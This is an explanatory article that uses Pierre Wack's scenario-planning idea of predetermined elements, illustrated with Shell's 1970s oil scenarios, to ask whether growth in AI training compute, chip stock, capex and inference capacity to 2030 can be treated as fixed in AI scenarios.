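# Compute growth in AI scenarios: fixed background or open uncertainty?

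## What makes something predetermined in scenario planning?

Scenario planning helps people prepare for a future that nobody can forecast well. Planners write a scenario set, a small group of contrasting futures, and ask how a strategy or policy would fare in each. Companies and governments have used this method for half a century, and people now apply it to artificial intelligence. Planners call something a predetermined element if it is part of every scenario, and a critical uncertainty if the scenarios branch on it. The computing power behind AI systems has grown very fast for years, and a writer of AI scenarios can either treat continued growth as predetermined or have it slow in some scenarios.

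A scenario is a coherent story of how one development leads to another, whereas a forecast gives one expected path, perhaps with a range around it. In *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) stress that a scenario is neither a prediction nor a preference. They trace the approach to Herman Kahn and his co-author Wiener at the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. The oil company Shell took it up around 1970 and made it famous. The method is still in use, and *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) introduces a special issue of a management journal on it.

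### Wack's distinction

The idea of a predetermined element comes from Pierre Wack, an economist who directed Shell's business environment division from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) defined predetermined elements as events that have already happened "(or that almost certainly will occur)" but whose effects have not yet arrived. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. The flood will reach Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Because the rain has already fallen, someone in Benares can know about the flood a week ahead.

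Wack wrote that the future always contains some predetermined elements, but seldom enough to support a single-line forecast. He thought planners should explain the critical uncertainties to decision makers as fully as the predetermined elements. He also warned that errors in futures work usually come from poor observation, and less often from poor reasoning.

He cared so much about the fixed parts because of a failure of his own. While he worked at Shell's French company, his team built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil regime. The scenarios turned out to be nearly worthless for decisions, because each implied an obvious strategy and the strategies contradicted one another.

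Shell's central planners then repeated the experience on a larger scale. Their 1971 set had a surprise-free scenario, one with a tripling of the tax that oil-producing governments took, one with low growth, and one with more coal and nuclear power. The scenarios were internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but top management could not use them.

Wack considered and rejected the explanation that the managers could not cope with uncertainty, since they routinely decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on an exploration well. In drilling, they could reason from geological theory and comparable rock formations, but the scenarios gave them no basis for judging the uncertainties. Wack called such exercises "first-generation" scenarios. A manager given one scenario with oil at $20 a barrel and another at $40 learns only that the price is uncertain, which the manager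 already knew. Studying the uncertainties helped, because some of them turned out not to be uncertain.

### What Shell thought it knew before the oil shock

Shell's planners identified what was predetermined by looking at the oil producers one at a time. Under every 1971 scenario, Iran's reserves would shrink rapidly relative to its output, so Iran would have reason to stop expanding production and raise prices. Saudi Arabia had the reserves to produce far more, but except in the low-growth case it would earn more than its government could usefully spend, and oil left in the ground would then be a better investment than money in the bank. When the planners arranged the exporters in a grid by size of reserves and capacity to absorb revenue, they found that no country had plenty of both, so none had both the ability and the incentive to produce as much oil as consumers would soon want.

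Meanwhile, oil consumption was rising. Imports had long grown by about one million barrels a day each year, then by about two million, and the planners expected much larger increases by the mid-1970s. American gas output had levelled off, nuclear plants were late, and Japanese oil demand was growing by about 20% a year.

In September 1972 Wack's team presented two families of scenarios. The three A scenarios all had a supply disruption around the 1975 renegotiation of the Teheran price agreement, but differed in the response: private enterprise, government intervention, or no solution and hence a crisis. In the B family, enough oil appeared to avoid a disruption. These scenarios were meant to show managers what would have to happen for their existing expectations to hold. One of them, which the team called the "three-miracles" scenario, required very large discoveries in every oil province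 at once, producers willing to deplete their resources to suit consumers, and no war, accident or peak in demand, because the system would have no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in each province, and only a very small chance of finding them in all of the provinces.

By 1973, Wack wrote, the team saw the disruption itself as predetermined and put it into the surprise-free scenario. The planners did not claim to know when it would come, how high prices would go, or how the players would react. They identified only two developments that could delay it: a country able to spend the proceeds could discover reserves on the scale of the Middle East's, or consuming countries could seize producers. They ruled out both. They still wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five and fifteen years late, to measure how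 much Shell would regret having prepared for it.

The embargo came that autumn. This is the method's most celebrated success, but it deserves some scepticism because Wack was describing his own work twelve years later. Jefferson, an economist who joined the Shell scenario team in January 1974, provides a check on Wack's account in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He reports that oil reached only $6.15 a barrel in the highest case of the January 1973 scenario book. The book also forecast a break in price and supply before 1980. Jefferson's own guess, made outside the company, had been $10 to $12, and he writes that it proved correct. A Shell paper from May 1973 did single out one threatening scenario, but described it as resting on "an extreme assumption". Jefferson also dates the term "the Rapids", which Wack attaches to the 1973 scenarios, to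 a book of October 1974.

The planners correctly predicted that oil prices would rise but got the size and timing wrong, and later accounts probably make them sound a little more certain than they were. Still, they treated only a narrow claim as predetermined, and it held up. They expected prices to rise sharply and producers to restrain output at some point in the 1970s. The evidence for that claim did not also support a specific forecast, such as oil costing $6.15 in 1980.

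### Ranking by importance and uncertainty

Most scenario exercises today sort their material in a simpler way. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes the standard procedure. In a workshop of about two hours, participants list the forces driving change in their area and place each one on a grid, with importance to the policy question on the vertical axis and certainty of outcome on the horizontal axis. Important forces with certain outcomes call for action now. Forces of little importance are set aside or put on a watch list. Very important forces with uncertain outcomes are the critical uncertainties, and the scenarios are built only from these.

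To build the scenarios, the group turns each critical uncertainty into a line between two opposite outcomes. In GO-Science's project on a net-zero society, one line ran from low to high social cohesion and institutional trust. The group then crosses two independent lines to get four quadrants, each a different future. Everything the group placed on the "certain" side stays the same across all four. Mind Tools, a management training site, gives the rule that scenarios cannot differ over predetermined elements.

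That rule makes the sorting consequential, but the procedure offers little help with it. The grid has a side for "certain" but no criterion for what belongs there, so participants place each force by feel. Training material from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warns against assuming that a driver is highly certain just because it fits current trends. Selin (2025), in *Assess What Is Certain in a Sea of Unknowns*, adds from long practice that what one participant finds inevitable another may find deeply uncertain. Wack's useless French scenarios were themselves a two-by-two grid of important uncertainties, so the ranking can reproduce the fault he complained of unless somebody has first worked out what is fixed. Futurescreening (2015), a blog summarising later research in Wack's private papers, reports that he thought finding the predetermined elements should come first because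 it uncovers the true uncertainties.

### A test in three questions

Wack's cases suggest a criterion that the grid lacks. It takes the form of three questions to put to any factor that someone proposes to hold fixed:

1. Has the cause already happened?
2. Will its effect arrive within the planning horizon?
3. Could any actor still stop it?

An element is predetermined if the answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no, in that order. The Ganges flood easily qualifies for a planner in Benares who looks a month ahead. For one who looks only five days ahead, the flood is real but irrelevant, because it takes about a week to arrive.

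Population ageing also counts as predetermined. Everyone who will turn 70 in 2045 was born in 1975, so the cause has already happened and the date of its effect is known. The ratio of people over 65 to people aged 20 to 64 is nearly as predictable twenty years ahead, because everyone who will be in either group is already alive. Migration can shift the ratio in a particular country, and a catastrophe could shift it anywhere, but no policy can undo population ageing. Selin uses the same example to show why the time horizon matters, since a new government can overturn a regulatory timetable but not a demographic transition.

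A sales trend can look as dependable as population ageing without being predetermined. Wack noted that before 1973 the oil industry had grown more steadily than any other major industry. Demand had always outpaced national income, and Shell's managers thought overbuilding was harmless because a year or two of normal growth would absorb it. But no past event determined next year's oil sales the way births determine later ageing. Sales depended on millions of purchases that nobody had yet made, at a price nobody had yet set, and every buyer could decide otherwise. A respected oil company was still extrapolating the trend in 1978, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside its forecast range. A long, smooth sales curve shows that buyers made similar decisions under past conditions, but it doesn't show that those conditions will last.

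Some practitioners use a looser standard. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* counts as inevitable the consequences of both past events and trends that are "already well developed". Wack's own definition also leaves a gap by including events that "almost certainly will occur". Including them is reasonable, since planners shouldn't treat tomorrow's high tide as uncertain, but the near-certainty has to come from some mechanism other than the trend in question. Otherwise, planners would be using the trend as evidence for its own continuation.

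Announced plans need the same care. In January 1976 Shell's planners expected nuclear power to approach half of electricity generation by 1990, and that May they expected it to triple by 1980. Governments had programmes and utilities had placed orders, so this growth looked as if it was already under way. Yet a 1975 Shell scenario book had already noted that utilities were deferring and cancelling nuclear plants, and had called the alternative energy programmes mostly "empty words and paper tigers". Jefferson records that Shell withdrew its support for nuclear in 1978 because of the long lead times, the years between deciding to build a plant and having it in use. With a five-year lead time, any plant running in five years must be under way now, but someone can still cancel it before then.

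The last of the three questions is the hardest, because "could" can refer to what is physically possible or to what people are willing to do. Nobody can undo the monsoon, but the consuming governments of 1973 could have cut their oil use. After talking to those governments, Shell's planners concluded that they would react only after the fact, and so assumed that they would not make cuts. The planners were right, but a judgement about political will is less certain than a physical limit. An honest analyst who answers "no" to this question records which of the two the answer is based on.

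The distinction is influential but has had little systematic testing. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, observed that Wack's two articles were among the most cited in the field and that empirical research on his contribution was lacking. The three questions have no measured success rate, so they are best treated as a way to argue more carefully.

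### The vocabulary of compute

In AI, "compute" means computing power, and it covers several quantities that can grow at different speeds. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make one model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, would deliver about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs at a given time are called frontier training runs.

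Inference compute is the compute used to run a model after training, when it answers questions or does tasks. Training, inference and research experiments all draw on the compute stock, the combined power of all the AI chips installed at a given time. Capital expenditure, or capex, is company spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them, and it adds to the compute stock after a lead time. Because developers choose how to divide the stock, they can keep increasing training compute for a while without a larger stock, by giving a single run more chips or more months. "Compute will keep growing" is therefore several claims, and each needs its own answers to the three questions.

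Much else in an AI scenario depends on compute growth. Developers have found that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, though how far this will continue is disputed. The compute a scenario assumes for each year therefore helps determine when its AI systems can do a given kind of work. It also affects how many copies of those systems can run at once, what they cost to use, how many companies can afford to compete at the frontier, and how much electricity and capital the industry uses. Using the same compute path in every scenario in a set fixes much of this in advance.

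Selin gives the example of an electric utility planning for the demand from AI. If it assumes that more efficient chips will hold demand down, it may build too little. If it assumes that AI's demand for power is nearly unlimited, it may expand capacity aggressively. She asks which assumption the utility should treat as a certainty and which it should explore through alternative scenarios, but she does not answer. On the test above, the chips already running in data centres are like the rain already in the river, while the chips that companies will order in 2028 are closer to next year's oil sales. Half-built sites and signed contracts fall between the two and are harder to classify.

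## What exactly is growing, and how fast?

The largest training runs, the compute stock, spending on data centres and the compute used to run models have grown at different rates, and since 2025 they have not always moved together. Most of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres, so a mistake in its methods would affect nearly every figure below.

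### The largest training runs

The usual figure, from a 2024 Epoch AI review, is that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. Epoch AI estimates the FLOP used to train each "notable" model, meaning one that is highly cited, sets a record on a recognised test, matters historically or has many users. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of those estimates over time, and the slope gives the yearly growth factor. For models published between 2010 and May 2024, the factor was 4.1 (90% confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6). Epoch AI's later update of the series gives 4.4.

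Scenario writers usually care about frontier models, which Epoch AI defines here as those among the ten largest by compute when released. Their compute grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but growth slowed around 2018 and has been about 4.2-fold a year since then (3.6 to 4.9). Epoch suggests, though not confidently, that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

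The result also depends on which models and years are included, and the confidence interval does not reflect those choices. Epoch excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers estimated growth since 2018 to 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary puts compute growth for large language models, the kind behind chatbots, at about 5 times a year since 2020, with an interval of 4 to 6. When Epoch fitted only the models published between February 2022 and May 2024, it got 4.4 times a year with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. About two years of data therefore give little evidence about whether the trend has recently changed.

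Epoch AI also checked whether the trend could have predicted later models. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If compute had grown 4 times a year from there, it would have reached 10^25 by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Growth of 5 times a year would have given 3 × 10^25. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25, but this isn't an independent test because the data behind those growth rates included GPT-4. With only the data available in mid-2020, Epoch would have used a rate between 3 and 7 times a year, which implies roughly 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The estimate falls within that range, but the range spans almost a factor of nine after less than three years.

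Small differences in the growth rate compound quickly. Over four years, growth of 4 times a year multiplies training compute by 256, and growth of 5 times multiplies it by 625.

### More chips, better chips, longer runs

Epoch AI estimated how much the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs have each contributed to the growth of training compute since 2018, based on the ten largest models at each point in time.

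| Factor | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |

The shares come from the logarithms of the growth factors, because the factors multiply. The product of the three medians is 1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 3.6, which is less than the 4.2 times a year that Epoch measured directly for the same group of models. They differ because developers disclose different things about different models, so each row covers a somewhat different set. When Epoch used only models with all three numbers, the product grew by 4.3 times a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate. The work developers get out of each chip may also be growing by about 1.1 times a year, but only 22 models had the data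 to check this, and Epoch left it out.

If run length had stayed constant since 2018, training compute would have grown by only about 2.4 times a year. For language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year (1.3 to 1.5), and developers can't keep lengthening them indefinitely. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth. Most of the rest comes from developers choosing to buy or rent more chips and use them for longer, and they could choose differently in future.

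### GPT-5 and the missing estimates for 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern in which each whole-number GPT used about 100 times the training compute of its predecessor. Following that pattern would have taken around 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. The exact amounts are uncertain.

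Epoch bases its explanation on the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from large amounts of data, and in post-training, the developer trains it to do particular kinds of task well. Pre-training used to take about 100 times more compute than post-training. Around September 2024, developers found post-training methods, now used in "reasoning" models, that let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI applied the new methods to a model smaller than GPT-4.5 because applying them to one that large would have taken time and experiments it could not spare while competitors were gaining on it.

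OpenAI's total use of compute for research and development probably still rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on projections from the news outlet The Information and an assumption about how quickly chips lose value. A scenario that tracked only final training runs would have shown OpenAI slowing down in 2025, while one that tracked this spending would have shown an increase of about 80%.

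Other developers had also been getting better results without much larger runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform its rivals. The trend in the largest runs is therefore a poor guide to how much compute went into the best model of a given year.

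Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that rate it would soon match pre-training compute, and the total would start rising again. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of its compute, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

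The same problem affects the rest of the 2026 frontier. There appear to be no public compute estimates for any of the year's closed models, which developers sell access to but do not release. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) acknowledged that data on such models had been limited since early 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

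Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later. That is growth of 4 times a year, so the trend in the largest runs still held in mid-2025. For it to have held until November 2026, somebody must by now have trained a model with roughly 3 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If nobody has gone beyond Grok 4, average growth since GPT-4 has fallen to about 2.4 times a year. The public evidence is compatible with both, so anyone who says in late 2026 that the training trend is intact is extrapolating from 2025. Developers certainly have enough chips for larger runs than they did in 2025, but GPT-5 showed that a company with more compute may still choose a smaller run.

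### The compute stock

There is better evidence on the number of chips, because the companies that make them publish accounts. Epoch AI uses those accounts to estimate how many chips of each type were sold, then converts them into "H100-equivalents" based on how many operations each performs relative to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. On this measure, it estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling about every seven months. It also estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier.

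Estimates of chip sales are more uncertain for some chipmakers than for others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000. Its estimate for Google's TPU v5e in the same quarter is 358,000, with a range of 216,000 to 535,000. Epoch warns against taking its ranges for Huawei too literally, and calls some of its Amazon figures speculative. Chips also take time to start running in data centres after they are sold. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million were.

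The newest data suggest that growth has slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Any such slowing may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, starts to appear in its sales.

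These two growth rates are consistent, because if additions keep growing by 2.5 times a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. The 3.3 figure is an average that includes the surge of 2023, so it probably overstates current growth. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview of its research, put one-year growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times. A scenario that assumes growth of 3.3 instead of 2.5 times a year will have about three times as much compute after four years.

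Training compute appears to have grown much faster than the stock of installed compute, but much of the difference comes from the units. Training compute is a total number of operations, while the stock is a number of operations per second. Because runs were getting longer, the rate at which the largest runs used compute grew only about 2.4 to 2.7 times a year, close to the growth of the stock. Training can also outpace the stock if runs take up a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimated that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way, so training could outpace the stock for some time.

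Developers often want the chips for a run in one place, so the size of the largest site matters too. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s that month to 300,000 in June 2025.

### Spending on AI infrastructure

Published capex totals sometimes cover four companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta) and sometimes add Oracle, and mixing the two distorts the growth rate. For the four, The Tribune (2026) gives a total from the investment bank Jefferies of $202 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 108% on a year earlier, which implies a year-earlier figure of about $97 billion. For all five, PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) gives a total from company filings of $230.4 billion in the most recent quarter, up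 from $105.8 billion a year earlier.

| Companies | Q3 2024 (implied) | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Growth, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | about $57bn | about $97bn (implied) | $202bn | 108% |
| Five, with Oracle | about $62bn | $105.8bn | $230.4bn | 118% |

The 2024 figures are rough, calculated backward from 2025 using the growth rate of about 70% that Epoch AI gives for the large cloud companies' capex in 2025. Comparing the five-company total for 2026 with the four-company total for 2025 would give growth of 137%, well above either true rate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that these companies' capex had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

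The dollar amounts are much more certain than the chip estimates, since they come from company accounts. The share spent on AI is less clear, because capex also includes offices, warehouses and ordinary servers.

Compute grows faster than spending because chips deliver more compute per dollar each year, about 30% more by Epoch AI's estimate. Capex growth of 70% should therefore buy about 2.2 times as much new compute each year (1.7 × 1.3), and a doubling should buy about 2.6 times as much. Measured growth in new capacity is slightly above the first figure and slightly below the second. Although capex growth sped up from about 70% in 2025 to more than 100% in 2026, Epoch had seen no matching acceleration in chip additions by October. It is too early to tell why, but companies may be paying for land, buildings and power before the chips arrive, and some of the money may be going to higher prices.

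AI developers' spending has grown faster than the cloud companies'. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Both companies rent most of their chips from cloud providers, so their spending partly pays for the capex in the table and shouldn't be added to it.

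### Training, research and inference

The least is known about how companies divide their compute. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a roughly 17-fold increase in two years. The 90% interval for the last figure is 1.25 to 2.19 million. For Google DeepMind, which shares chips with the rest of Google, the interval is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million.

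Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025. In 2024, R&D had a larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final training runs. If OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled while inference's share rose, inference compute must have grown by more than that factor and R&D compute by less. These are reported figures for two years at one company, so there is no measured growth rate for the split across the industry and no way to estimate the error on one.

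Inference capacity, which is how much text the world's chips could produce if they were all running AI models, is easier to estimate. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how fast 3.4 million of Nvidia's recent chips, about 40% of the world's compute, could run an openly available model called Kimi K2.6. A chip's arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it reads a request, while the speed at which it can move data out of memory usually limits how fast it writes an answer. The estimate was adjusted to fit 111 real test runs, in which the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

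They concluded that these chips could write about 20 billion tokens a second when each request was 8,000 tokens long, but only about 500 million when it was 128,000 tokens long. Capacity therefore varies by a factor of 40 with the type of work, but the growth estimates were closer together. The chips' combined arithmetic speed was growing by 3.4 times a year and their memory speed by 4.1 times, and the researchers expected inference capacity for a fixed model to grow by about 3.4 times a year.

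In November Epoch AI reported a larger gap, with capacity for agentic inference growing 4.6 times in one year while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. Agentic AI systems carry out tasks over many steps, often reading long inputs at each step. The comparison uses a new index that, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. Newer chips have improved in these respects too, so they can do more agentic work than their arithmetic speed suggests.

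The May and November figures for inference, 3.4 and 4.6 times a year, use different methods and cover different kinds of work, and the gap between them fairly indicates how uncertain this growth rate is. Both are estimates of what the chips could produce. Actual use appears to be growing faster. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed was growing about 10 times a year, both at Google and across all providers. Some of that increase probably came from smaller and cheaper models, so the compute used for inference may not have grown as much.

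## How much of the growth to 2030 is already committed?

Compute growth to 2030 counts as predetermined only where companies have already decided to buy the chips and build the data centres, and are unlikely to change their minds.

The case for treating compute growth to 2030 as fixed has become much stronger since 2024, because it no longer depends only on extending the trend line. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in November that the largest AI data centre it tracks, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had 1,037 megawatts (MW) of working capacity for its computers. That is more power than the city of San Diego uses on average. The site should reach 1,925 MW in 2028, and four others, built for Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, should each pass 1,500 MW by then.

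Companies have also committed to large amounts of future spending. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases and $152 billion in leases not yet begun and other obligations, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. The total is about five times Alphabet's 2026 capex. Chip sales are still rising. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), an article on a German investor site, puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $107.6 billion for the third quarter and the company's forecast for the fourth at $130 billion.

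All this covers about two years. To extend the case to 2030, its defenders also have to show that physical limits won't prevent the growth. Epoch AI made the fullest attempt at that in 2024.

### What the world could supply by 2030

Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years at that pace would give about 2 × 10^29, or 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch estimated what a developer could obtain by 2030 under four possible constraints, then calculated the largest feasible run.

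| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several campuses | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Limited by delays inside and between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

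Power was the tightest constraint. The researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100 chips and about 27 MW to reach 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But they expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

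They then estimated how much power one company could get. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the 30 GW and used 80% of its share for a single run, that run would have about 8 GW, which is enough.

The researchers worried more about packaging, which joins processors to stacks of fast memory, and memory production than about making the processors. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. They assumed that one developer could get at most about a fifth of the supply, so the world would need about 100 million. Based on manufacturers' plans, they expected chip output to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Their middle estimate would provide enough chips for a run of 9 × 10^29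 FLOP.

Data was the most uncertain constraint. The web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, about 30 times as much as the largest known training set. Developers normally increase data and model size together, so 30 times the data would go with a model 30 times as large and a training run using 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. That falls short of the target, but images and video could roughly triple the stock of data. These figures exclude AI-generated data, which might increase the stock much further.

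Latency is the delay while chips finish each calculation and pass results to one another. A model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and adding chips does not remove the delay within each batch. Larger models need more batches, and each batch passes through more layers. The researchers estimate that latency becomes a problem only for runs at least 15 times larger than the one they were testing.

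They concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. They did not estimate whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars it would cost, and called that question outside their scope.

The weak point of the feasibility estimate is its assumption about how much of the world's AI compute a single training run can use. It assumes that one company holds a third of the total and devotes 80% of its share to the run, which gives that run about 26% of all AI capacity. The 80% figure itself assumes that training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, which is the trend the estimate is meant to test. Epoch AI later estimated that a frontier run used about 2.5% of capacity. A developer could reach the feasible size only by concentrating its chips about ten times more than developers do now, or by waiting for the total to grow.

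### From feasible to expected

In *AI in 2030* (2025), Epoch AI moved from what could happen to what it expected. It assumed growth would continue unless it found reasons to think otherwise. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs would use about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, around 1,000 times as much as in 2025. Such a run would need a cluster costing about $200 billion and would draw about 10 GW. Epoch AI also expected the world's installed AI computing power to grow 2.3-fold a year. AI developers' revenue had been growing about threefold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to justify the spending.

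The researchers listed several things that could break the trend:

- Investors could lose confidence, or governments could regulate AI tightly.
- Chips or electricity could run short.
- AI could automate much of its own research, which might push growth above the trend.
- Developers could move clusters from training to inference, or find a much cheaper way to train.

They thought a breakthrough in training was unlikely to change the growth of compute, because even the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had not changed it. They found none of the other reasons strong enough to change their default.

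Extrapolation alone can't show that growth is predetermined, but the report also states that companies had already "priced in" the next generation of clusters up to 2028, and that the largest were under construction. This is separate evidence of commitment for about three years, and the rest was a forecast. Epoch AI's summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, similarly says that electricity is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028 and that power problems after that are probably solvable.

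### How the estimates compare with 2026

Chip supply has grown at a rate near the optimistic end of the 2024 study. Output growth of 30% to 100% a year, combined with the 44% yearly improvement in chip speed assumed in the study, implies that new computing power would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. The measured factor since 2024 is about 2.5. The installed stock grew about 2.6-fold over the past year, slightly faster than the 2.3-fold a year in *AI in 2030*.

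By the end of 2025, companies had bought around 20 million H100-equivalents, which is what a single run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need. Growth of 2.6 times during 2026 would bring the total to about 52 million. If annual purchases then stayed at their 2026 level, the total would still pass 100 million in 2028. The chips for such a run will therefore probably exist even if purchases stop growing, but it is much less certain that one developer would have enough of them and use them all at once.

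Memory supply looks tighter. In 2024 the makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold nearly all their production until 2026. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, now expects the company's capex to rise in early 2027, partly because memory and storage cost more, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). At higher prices, the same budget buys less compute.

Total power supply is probably also ahead of the 2024 study, whose central case had AI data centres in North America using about 9 or 10 GW by the end of 2026. A July 2026 guide listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts AI's power use worldwide at tens of gigawatts, so North America has probably passed the study's figure.

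Progress at individual sites is less reassuring. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five data centres to reach a gigawatt this year. By November only New Carlisle had passed that mark on computer power alone. Epoch's forecasts of this kind also include cooling and other overheads, which add about a fifth. That would put xAI's Colossus 2 above a gigawatt and OpenAI's site at Abilene at about that level, so some of the five are probably late. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post from a firm that sells data-centre services, gives waits of 128 to 144 weeks for large transformers. In 2024 Epoch AI had put the wait at up to two years. The post also cites an estimate by Sightline Climate, a research firm, that 30% to 50% of the projects due in 2026 will be late.

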